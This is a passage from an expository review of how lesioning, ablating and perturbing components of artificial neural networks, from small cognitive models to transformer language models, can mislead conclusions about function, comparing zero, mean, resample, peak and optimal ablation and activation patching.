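| Removing hub units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaling weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

Each kind of damage has its own scale of severity, so the signs are easier to compare across rows than the sizes. With P1, the original result held. Cutting connections affected the naming of both categories about equally, and noise affected animal naming more. With P2, cutting connections harmed the naming of man-made objects more, which is the opposite of the encephalitis pattern. Noise still harmed animal naming more, but less strongly than with P1.

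The P2 networks are a problem for inferring separate machinery from opposite deficits. The same networks produced opposite deficits depending on whether the researchers cut connections or added noise, even though the hub has no separate parts for animals and man-made objects and both kinds of damage fell at random on the same connections. The differences were small but consistent enough to distinguish from zero.

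To check that P2 was not a fluke, Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the same template and trained one network on each of the 20. The mean difference was −0.012 for cutting connections (standard deviation 0.006) and +0.039 for noise (standard deviation 0.019), which supports the finding that the two have opposite effects. The evidence was much weaker for removing units (mean −0.006, standard deviation 0.017) and scaling (mean −0.007, standard deviation 0.008). Changing the length of training and the learning rate did not qualitatively change the P2 results.

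### What the training set contributed

The results did not fit well with the idea that cutting connections dims representations while noise distorts them. Cutting would dim activity if most weights were positive, but in the trained networks only 43 to 54 per cent were, depending on the layer, so random cutting removed inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling down the weights dims a network more directly, and it harmed performance on animals more with P1 and on man-made objects more with P2.

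Guest and colleagues also checked whether the attractors for animals were closer together, which would make them easier to confuse. They were closer in both training sets. With P1, the average distance was 4.08 for animals and 4.20 for man-made objects, and with P2 it was 4.24 and 4.35. The gap was almost the same, so it cannot explain why the effect of cutting connections changed. Attractors may not be necessary for the effect, since a network without feedback, and therefore without attractors, also responded differently to cutting and noise when trained on the same items.

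The number of features each item had explained the results better. Animals had an average of about 42 features in P1 and 36 in P2, while the averages for man-made objects differed by only one or two. When the researchers gave the animals in a P2-based set about as many features as those in P1, the network behaved as if it had been trained on P1. They concluded that having many features and being easily confused have opposite effects on how well an item survives when connections are cut. In P1 the two effects happen to balance, which produces the even loss resembling semantic dementia.

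This explains why the cutting results changed between the training sets, but not exactly why noise acts differently from cutting. One likely reason is that noise creates connections where there were almost none, while cutting leaves the surviving weights unchanged. The strongest weights from the features into the hub were only about 1.0 to 1.2, so noise of up to ±1 was too large to count as mild and could turn a negligible connection into one of the strongest.

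A researcher studying what the hub normally does would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the method. Cutting connections in a P2 network suggests that the hub matters more for man-made objects, while adding noise suggests that it matters more for animals. Neither conclusion describes the hub well, since it serves both categories. The deficits reflect how each kind of damage interacts with the items the network has learned.

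### Equivalent damage in a network that makes coffee

Guest and colleagues found much more agreement in their second case, a model of everyday action by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut. The network takes as input the object being looked at and the object being held, and outputs the next action, such as picking up a spoon. It tracks its place in a task through context units, which store the activations of its hidden units (those between input and output) from the previous step.

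The researchers trained 12 copies on four ways of making coffee, each with 37 steps, and two ways of making tea, each with 20. They then ran each copy 500 times on each task under five kinds of damage. In the first experiment, they used mild or moderate levels:

| Damage | Level | Where errors occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on context activations | σ = 0.10 | Mostly between subtasks |
| Noise on weights from context units | σ = 0.05 | Mostly between subtasks |
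| Cutting connections from context units | 5% | Mostly between subtasks |
| Removing context units | 5% | Mostly between subtasks |
| Scaling weights | Below 0.88 for coffee, 0.49 for tea | Between subtasks |

The network had no explicit information about where one subtask (a group of actions, such as adding sugar) ended and the next began, but its errors clustered at those points. With the first four kinds of damage, mild to moderate damage mainly made it skip or insert whole subtasks, while severe damage disrupted the actions within a subtask. The severity of the damage therefore affected the errors more than its form did.

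The exception was scaling, which had no effect until the factor fell below a threshold that differed between tasks, and then caused only omissions. The threshold unit described earlier behaved similarly. Scaling preserves the relative strengths of the weights, so the network can still select the right action when all its signals are weaker. The other kinds of damage change the pattern of activity that represents the network's place in the task.

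Guest and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to their training sets. In the semantic network, animals and man-made objects differed in how many features they had and how much those features overlapped. Such differences played no direct role in the action network's errors. The researchers speculate that the action network would respond differently to different kinds of damage if it had to act on objects with different numbers of features.

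The training set still shaped the errors. The damaged network tended to leave out whole subtasks while making coffee and to insert extra ones while making tea. It was trained on only these two drinks, which were similar except that coffee required cream, so it skipped the cream when it slipped from coffee into tea and added cream when it slipped from tea into coffee. Botvinick and Plaut had compared the network's omissions with those of patients with frontal brain damage, who also often leave out steps. Guest and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many more tasks might mostly insert actions instead. All four kinds of damage could therefore produce similar errors and still give a misleading account of why patients omit steps.

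Two kinds of noise can produce similar average errors but differ in how consistent those errors are across trials, a difference that average accuracy alone would not show. Noise added once to the weights stays the same, so the network tends to repeat its mistakes. Noise on the activations changes at every step, so the network may name an object correctly once and fail the next time. Guest and colleagues suggest that weight noise would be the better model for patients who give the same answer each time they see an item.

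It is worth repeating an experiment with several kinds of damage and more than one training set. A result that holds across kinds of damage is less likely to come from one technique, while a result that changes may reflect the technique more than the part.

### Concentrated and spread-out damage

A researcher can remove the same amount of signal by silencing a few units or by weakening many. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared these options in AlexNet, an image classifier much larger than the networks above. They either cut a random share of the connections into a layer or removed the same share of its units with all their incoming connections, so both treatments cut the same number of connections.

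Removing units did significantly more harm than cutting the same percentage of connections at every level from 10 to 90 per cent, except in the second layer at 90 per cent, where it was no worse. Cheney and colleagues suggest that some units detect a visual feature that no other unit detects. Removing such a unit loses the feature entirely, while a unit that has lost some of its connections may still detect it roughly.

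The effect also depended on the layer. The intact network had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of images. Cutting half the connections into any one of the last three convolutional layers (layers that detect features across the whole image) left this accuracy at 70.8 per cent or more. The same damage to the first layer reduced it to 26.9 per cent. Each figure averages only three to five runs, but the gap is far too large for the small number of runs to matter much.

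Two of AlexNet's later, fully connected layers lost less than 5 per cent of their performance even with 80 per cent of their connections cut. These layers were trained with dropout, which switches off units at random during training, so they had learned to work with many of their inputs missing. Random deletion puts them in a state they were often in during training. How natural a disturbance is therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

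The same experiments show that the size of a change to the weights is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. Cheney and colleagues added noise to every weight in a layer, with a standard deviation equal to that of the weights. In the layers after the second, performance fell by less than 6 per cent. When they cut 70 per cent of the connections in those layers, they report only that performance fell by less than 30 per cent. If the weights average about zero, the noise is the larger change, with a root-mean-square size of 1 standard deviation compared with 0.84 for the cuts. The cuts may do more harm because they also weaken the signal to about 30 per cent of its strength, whereas the noise leaves it at full strength on average.

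*Built to Last* tested concentrated and spread-out damage in the simulated moth brain, and there spread-out damage was worse. The lifelike injury left 15 per cent of the affected neurons working normally, halved the firing of 35 per cent and silenced another 35 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent kept about 70 per cent of their firing. The average surviving signal was therefore:

0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.43

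Injuring 100 neurons in this way removes as much signal as ablating 57, so ablation should be about 1.75 times as harmful per neuron. The researchers tested this prediction in simulated moths, with more than 60 moths per condition. They applied each kind of damage to between 0 and 60 per cent of the neurons and measured the response of an output neuron.

The close match among the receptor neurons is weaker evidence than it looks. Each simulated receptor stands for about 500 real ones, and the researchers injured it by converting the lifelike injury into an equivalent amount of ablation. The two kinds of damage were therefore bound to agree closely, except for small differences in how the injury filtered strong and weak signals.

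The next stage gives a more independent test because the researchers injured its simulated projection neurons, about five for each processing site, one by one. Ablating them did roughly 50 per cent less harm than predicted from the lifelike injury. The researchers suggest that the lifelike injury affected more neurons and so distorted the signal more broadly, even though the total loss was nominally the same.

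They use simple gates to show how this can happen. Suppose a neuron fires if at least one of two inputs exceeds 0.6, and both inputs are normally 1. Silencing one input has no effect, because the other still exceeds 0.6. Halving both removes the same total signal but stops the neuron from firing. If the neuron instead needs both inputs to exceed 0.4, silencing one input stops it from firing, and halving both does not.

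Spreading damage thinly does not always make it milder. Spread-out damage did less harm than concentrated damage in AlexNet but more in the moth model, though the two comparisons are not exactly equivalent, since one cut connections and the other weakened neurons. The graded injury in the moth study resembles what happens to real neurons after a blow to the head, but that doesn't make it closer to the normal working state of a healthy brain.

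### Every part of a game-playing network

Most of these experiments compared the overall effects of damage. Fakhar and Hilgetag asked whether lesions could be used to identify what each part of a network contributed, and chose a network small enough to examine completely. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and played the arcade game *Space Invaders*, in which the player shoots at descending aliens. An algorithm evolved both the connections and their weights, so the researchers did not design the network's structure.

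The network played poorly, scoring 337 on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a typical human. But it had learned something useful, since its score fell to 175 when the researchers replaced its input with noise and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

Each neuron and each connection was first removed on its own, and each lesion was tested in 512 trials of 16 games. Two input neurons appeared to be important, while removing either of two other neurons improved the score. The most damaging connection to lose was the one from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 entirely, along with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

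The researchers then tested a sample of the possible combinations, since there are 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) for neurons and more than two quadrillion for connections. They drew 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, and estimated each part's Shapley value from its contributions in those orders. In total they tested about 70,000 combinations, with 16 games for each.

By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and its connection to itself had a high positive value. A connection from an input to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although removing it alone made little difference. In a second calculation, of how pairs of connections interact, these two connections had by far the strongest interaction.

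Recordings of the network's activity showed why. Neuron 0 stood for "do nothing". The input connection excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the network kept selecting that action, so its score collapsed. In a small version of the Sprague effect, removing the input connection as well restored the score, because there was no longer any excitation to suppress.

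A simplified calculation shows where the values come from. Let performance be 1 when the network plays normally and 0 when it freezes, which happens only when the input connection is present and the self-connection is missing. With both connections removed, performance is 1. If the self-connection is restored first, performance stays at 1 throughout. If the input connection is restored first, performance falls to 0, and restoring the self-connection then returns it to 1. Averaging each connection's effect over the two orders gives Shapley values of +½ for the self-connection and −½ for the input connection.

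The negative value comes entirely from the case where the self-connection is missing, so it does not mean that the intact network would play better without the input connection. Similarly, neuron 0 ranked first even though removing it from the intact network did no harm, so its high value must come from networks that had already lost other parts. The single lesions correctly showed what the intact network could do without, but they were misleading about function because they made the self-connection look like a source of skill when it was only correcting for another connection.

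Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the changes had no clear relation to the Shapley values. This would be expected if the deficits partly reflected how far each lesion pushed the rest of the network into an abnormal regime. It isn't proof, since removing an important part would also disturb a lot of activity. But the results show that two measures taken from the same single lesions can agree with each other and still fail to capture how the parts interact.

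The researchers chose the combinations of lesions at random, but every lesion was a complete disconnection. Any improvement over single lesions therefore came from removing parts together, not from disturbing them more gently. Fakhar and Hilgetag mention adding noise as an alternative but did not try it. The Shapley values drew attention to two connections but did not by themselves explain the mechanism, which the researchers worked out by recording the neurons' activity.

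Even without Shapley values, removing parts in pairs can reveal what single lesions miss. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits. For one pair of units, more than half of the images of one digit were misclassified only when both were missing, which suggests that either unit could do the job. Removing units could also improve accuracy. Removing two units separately raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points, while removing both raised it by 5.2, more than the sum of the separate gains.

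Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) later extended the approach to contributions that change over time. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, they applied combined lesions to simple examples and artificial networks. They found that a unit's recorded activity may not indicate how much it contributes, because the rest of the network transforms its signal before it reaches the output. Once lesions have identified the parts involved, recordings can explain the mechanism, as they did for neuron 0, but they may be a poor way to choose those parts.

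Researchers have also applied the method to people. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* treats brain regions as the players and the damage in each stroke patient as one combination of lesions. But researchers cannot choose these combinations. Stroke damage follows the blood supply, so neighbouring regions are often damaged together, and many of the combinations needed to separate the regions' contributions rarely or never occur.

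## What to put in place of a removed activation in language models

In a language model, unlike a stroke patient, a researcher can remove any part, but has to decide what to put in its place.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks called MLPs process each token further. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

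*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to substitute some value. Adding nothing to the residual stream is the same as adding zero, and later layers may treat a zero quite differently from "no information".

### Zero, the mean and their critics

The output of a head on input *x* has a constant part and a varying part:

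*a*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*)

Here μ is the average output over a reference set of inputs, and δ(*x*) is the deviation from that average on input *x*. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(*x*). A head that adds the same vector on every input, like the constant input to the threshold unit described earlier, can therefore look important only under zero ablation.

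Zero and mean ablation should therefore give similar results when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this by ablating units involved in grammar both ways and comparing the drops in accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations were tiny, the drops correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero. Many early comparisons of ablation methods used GPT-2, so they may overstate how much the choice between zero and the mean matters in other models.

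The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference in Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by only about 6 per cent.

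Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by resampling every activation that the explanation treats as unimportant. Its supporters prefer resample ablation to zero and mean ablation.

One problem with replacing an activation with zero or its mean is that the network may not normally produce those values. For example, if the activations of two neurons are always spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where the activations never lie.

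Replacing an activation with a fixed value, such as its mean, can change performance for reasons unrelated to the component's job. Suppose the replacement makes a network's numerical answers larger. Ablation will then seem to hurt performance on inputs where the answers are usually too high and improve it where they are usually too low, even though the component could be irrelevant in both cases.

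The last objection to zero ablation is that it can activate a backup, which hides the removed module's normal role. Imagine a network trained with dropout that normally uses modules 1 and 2, but switches to module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of module 2 activates module 3, so module 2 seems to do nothing. Resampling gives module 2 a wrong but non-zero output, so module 3 stays off and performance falls. In this example, zero ablation correctly shows that the network can work without module 2, but not that the network normally uses it.

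Some researchers still defend zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it because, in preliminary experiments, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Zero ablation was meant as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off. But a larger effect is not necessarily a more accurate measure of what the heads normally contribute.

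### Lost information and abnormal input

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed that ablation does damage both by removing the information a neuron supplied and by pushing the rest of the network into an unusual state. They suggested that each neuron has a default activation when none of the features it responds to are present, and that the damage from the unusual state grows as the replacement value gets further from this default. Replacing the activation with any constant removes the same information, so if two constants do different amounts of damage, the difference must come from the unusual state.

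Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. To estimate that value, the method sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. For most neurons, this value is close to both zero and the mean. But some neurons' activations have two peaks, and the mean can then fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

They tested the method on randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of several transformers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after they ablated half of these neurons. Mistral and RoBERTa predict text, and ViT classifies images.

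| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

In Mistral, zero ablation lowered accuracy by 12.0 percentage points and peak ablation lowered it by 8.8. The researchers reason that at least a quarter of the damage from zero ablation came from the choice of zero rather than from the lost information. Peak ablation did no better than zero ablation in ViT, and it did worse in RoBERTa when they ablated 90 per cent of the neurons (6.4 per cent correct, compared with 11.2). The best constant therefore depends on the model and on how much of it the researcher removes.

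Resampling did by far the most damage to the language models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for causal scrubbing, because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text, whereas causal scrubbing takes them from other inputs in the dataset under study. Their result shows that replacement activations can be natural for each neuron and still be very disruptive, because they bring in information about a different input.

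Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the original information. Spoofing can make a network respond as it would to another input. It can also combine conflicting information in a way that no training input did, making later activations incoherent.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, they proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

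*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

Here *M*(*x*) is the output of the intact network, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how much they differ. The average is over all inputs for the task. No formula gives *a*\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

The argument for *a*\* is that no replacement independent of the current input can do less damage on average. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use such replacements. If the replacement is random, its average damage is an average over many constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant, *a*\*. Since *a*\* also carries no information about the current input, any extra damage from these other methods must come from spoofing.

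Li and Janson measured the extra damage in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Anna gave a ball to" with "Tom". They ablated the attention heads and MLPs one at a time. Their benchmark was counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement activation from the same sentence with different names, so most of the inserted information still fits.

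| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was therefore avoidable. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so that result is not evidence for it. The size of the gap is more informative, and so is the correlation, because counterfactual ablation reduces spoofing in a different way. The gap is much larger than in Mistral, perhaps because Li and Janson fitted each constant to a narrow task, while Pochinkov and colleagues used one value per neuron for all kinds of text.

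Optimal ablation would also distinguish the two inputs of the threshold unit. Setting the permissive input *b* to its best constant, 1, does no damage, while any constant for the informative input *s* leaves accuracy at 50 per cent. But optimal ablation would still miss redundancy, because replacing one of two interchangeable units with the right constant does no damage. It also does not guarantee a normal state, since gradient descent may find a value that the component never takes. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every value may convey some information.

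### How the replacement changes a circuit's score

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that performs a task. To test a proposed circuit, they usually keep it intact, ablate everything else and measure faithfulness, which is how much of the original performance survives. This replaces activations in most of the network, so the replacement values can have much larger effects than when a researcher ablates a single attention head.

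*Through the Looking Glass* found that the components its method identified were necessary for the model's predictions but rarely sufficient, whether the researchers used zero, mean or resample ablation. When they removed these components, the results for the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points. When they kept only these components and replaced the rest, the original prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zero ablation, 5 per cent with mean ablation and 3 per cent with resample ablation. They attribute the higher figure for zero ablation to a cause unrelated to the circuit.

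Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how such scores depend on the test. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same procedure. They then retested a well-known circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The score compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

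faithfulness = 100 × (logit gap with only the circuit intact) / (logit gap in the full model)

The logit gap is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87 per cent, using mean ablation of whole components. Miller and colleagues found that resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave higher scores, with a median well above 100 per cent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Some other versions gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

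The score also depended on whether the logit gaps were averaged before or after the circuit's gap was converted to a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit gaps of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit alone has gaps of 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. In the IOI circuit, scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit can therefore behave very differently from the model on many sentences even when the average is near 100 per cent.

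Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to what the ablation preserves. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. It reads a string of characters and outputs the proportion of x's so far. One connection gives an attention head only the position of each character, and these positions are the same for every input. Like the threshold unit's constant input, the connection therefore appears unnecessary under resample ablation and essential under zero ablation.

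An earlier evaluation used zero ablation to decide which connections were correct, but tested search algorithms based on resampling. The algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to decide which connections were correct and to search for them, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". In the IOI task, for example, the model has to work out that a name should come next and which name it should be. Zero ablation outside the circuit removes both pieces of information, so the circuit has to do both jobs. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Neither result is wrong, because the two methods test the circuit on different tasks.

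Li and Janson suggest that some disagreement between scores is still due to spoofing. With optimal ablation, the best circuit they found had 29 per cent less loss than the published IOI circuit of the same size. With the other methods, they found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less loss than the published one. Li and Janson think the published circuit should be close to the best for its size because it came from a detailed study of the model, and the smaller gap under optimal ablation is more consistent with this. This is reasonable support for their method, though it assumes that the earlier study was largely right.

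*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and that a high score may reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads. The replacement can also change which search method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that some gradient-based methods for ranking components did well under interchange interventions, which use activations from another input, but much less well under zero ablation.

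### Noise on the input or another real word

Activation patching often does the reverse of ablation. The researcher runs the model on a normal sentence, then on a corrupted version, and then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation restored to its value from the normal run. If the right answer returns, that component probably carries information needed to produce it.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the sentence. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. The other replaces the key words with a similar real word or phrase, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", which should change the answer to "Where is it?" from Paris to Rome.

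They first looked at factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of sentences. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested that these layers were important for recalling facts. With real words, the peak was barely visible. Across their tests, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with real words.

To find out why the results differed on the IOI task, they looked inside GPT-2 small. Some attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. On normal sentences, these heads placed, on average, 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping a name preserved this pattern, with the roles of the two names reversed. Adding noise split the attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

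Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of a group of earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers do. This brought the logit gap back to 1.04 times its normal value after a word swap, but only 0.49 times after noise. Restoring the earlier heads was not enough after noise because it had disrupted the mechanism that uses the name, as well as removing the name's identity.

Noise also made one useful head look harmful. On ordinary sentences, this head helps by detecting repeated names, but its usual attention pattern largely disappeared when the researchers added noise. They recommend swapping real words instead of adding noise where possible, although they call their evidence that noise creates abnormal states tentative. Noise did not always exaggerate the result, and in some arithmetic tasks word swaps produced the sharper peaks.

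These results are a strong reason for caution about random perturbation, but they do not test mild noise. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so its variance was nine times as large. If the noise was independent of the embedding, it supplied 90 per cent of the variance of the result. Swapping a word replaces the original completely but still produces an ordinary sentence. Naturalness seems to have mattered more here than whether the change removed all the original information.

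Li and Janson found another problem with this kind of noise. In GPT-2 XL, they corrupted the subject of factual sentences with either noise or an optimal constant. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6 per cent to 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant, so the noise removed less of the information the model needed. The noise also showed less precisely where the information went. Restoring a group of five attention layers at the final token recovered up to 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, but at most 20.2 per cent with noise. For a set of layers that seemed unimportant, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise.

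Word swaps need pairs of sentences that match token by token, and for many behaviours there is no obvious sentence to swap in. The corrupted sentence is natural, but restoring one activation from the original mixes activations from the two sentences.

Noise scaled to a component's natural variation might avoid some of these problems, as it did for the threshold unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists mean, resample and optimal ablation, and Gaussian noise on the input embeddings, as alternatives to zero ablation, but does not list this kind of noise. The paper used zero ablation and then repeated its main experiments with mean ablation.

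### When an unnatural state matters

Most earlier arguments about abnormal states were indirect. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how far three common interventions move a language model's activations. The first adds the difference between two average activations. The second replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe them with a few features. The third swaps a chosen part of the activation pattern between two inputs.

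The earth mover's distance between two sets of activations is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. For all three interventions, the distance between natural and altered activations was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even when the intervention changed the model's behaviour as intended.

They also proved that swapping individual activations between inputs will eventually create an unnatural state in most networks. Suppose two activations can take any values within a circle of radius *r* around a centre. One natural state is *r* to the right of the centre, and another is *r* above it. Taking the horizontal value from the first and the vertical value from the second gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent further out than any natural state. Swapping is always safe only if every combination of the individual values can occur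 naturally. This is a precise form of the earlier objection to resample ablation.

An unnatural state is not necessarily a problem. If a layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, and the intervention adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then:

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*

The layer's output is the same, however unusual *h* + *v* may be. Similarly, if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect. Grant and colleagues argue that such changes are harmless to many claims about what the network does. This is the strongest reply to the demand that every intervention look natural, because it makes the network's behaviour the test.

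Their own example shows why the reply has limits. A small network has four inputs and three ReLU units:

*u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network's score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

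| State | Inputs *h* | Units *u* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 1, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

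Both altered states score as class A, but in case 1 the score comes entirely from *u*₃, which is inactive in every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the intervention had activated the normal route to A, when it had activated a new one. The last row, which follows from the same formulas, illustrates the objection to mean ablation. The average of the two natural A states scores zero, so the network assigns it to class B.

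The new route can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. The altered state in case 1 switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, although the signal would not naturally produce C below 1. An experiment that used only a weak signal would miss this switch. To show that a change is harmless, a researcher has to test it across the contexts the claim covers.

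One suggested check is to find the natural states nearest to the altered one, work out which part of the change they cannot account for, and add that part to many other natural states. If the outputs barely change, the unnatural part probably doesn't undermine claims about the output, though it may still affect claims about the steps inside the network. The researchers who suggest this check say they have no general method for deciding which shifts are harmful.

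Training the intervention to produce activations close to natural ones with the same meaning can reduce the shift away from natural activations. In a simulated task, this training lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Across 30 training runs, larger shifts went with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set, and the size of the shift accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in that accuracy. This is direct evidence that the shift can affect how well a conclusion generalises, though it comes from simple artificial data.

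### Checking the shift in practice

In some experiments on large models, the shift does not seem to explain the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B reports its confidence in an answer. It found that the model stored information about its confidence at the line break straight after the answer, before it had to state a rating.

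Replacing the activation at this position with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials partly disrupted the confidence rating. Swapping in an activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating on a high-confidence trial, and the opposite swap raised it. Control swaps between trials with the same confidence introduced an activation from another trial without changing the confidence it represented. The shifts in confidence exceeded the general disruption from these control swaps.

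The interventions moved the activations by amounts within the normal variation between trials. The shifts were about as large at the next token, where the same interventions had little or no effect on the rating. A small shift does not by itself show that the resulting activation is one the model would normally produce. If normal activations lay on a circle, for example, its centre would be closer to each of them than opposite points are to each other, yet the centre may never occur. The comparison with the next token is better evidence that the effect did not come from a general disturbance, because such a disturbance should have affected the rating from there too.

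Controls are just as important when a researcher removes heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested zero ablation of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The researchers chose five heads using one part of the data and tested them on the rest. Ablating these five had a larger effect than ablating random heads or heads from the same layers (both *p* = 0.001). But there was little evidence that the five heads were specific to copying. Their advantage over random heads in specificity was uncertain at first (*p* = 0.078) and weaker in a repeat (*p* = 0.274).

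In the same study, GPT-2 small scored 99.5 per cent on copying but 0 per cent on the arithmetic task used for comparison. Ablation could not lower the arithmetic score any further, so any head that affected copying would have looked specialised for copying. The researchers avoided this by measuring the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers.

By late 2026, no single replacement had become standard. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses mean ablation because it is more conservative than zero ablation, and compares the effects with those of ablating 200 randomly chosen components. Researchers now focus less on finding the best replacement and more on checking results this way, repeating experiments with a second replacement, and measuring the shift that the replacement causes.

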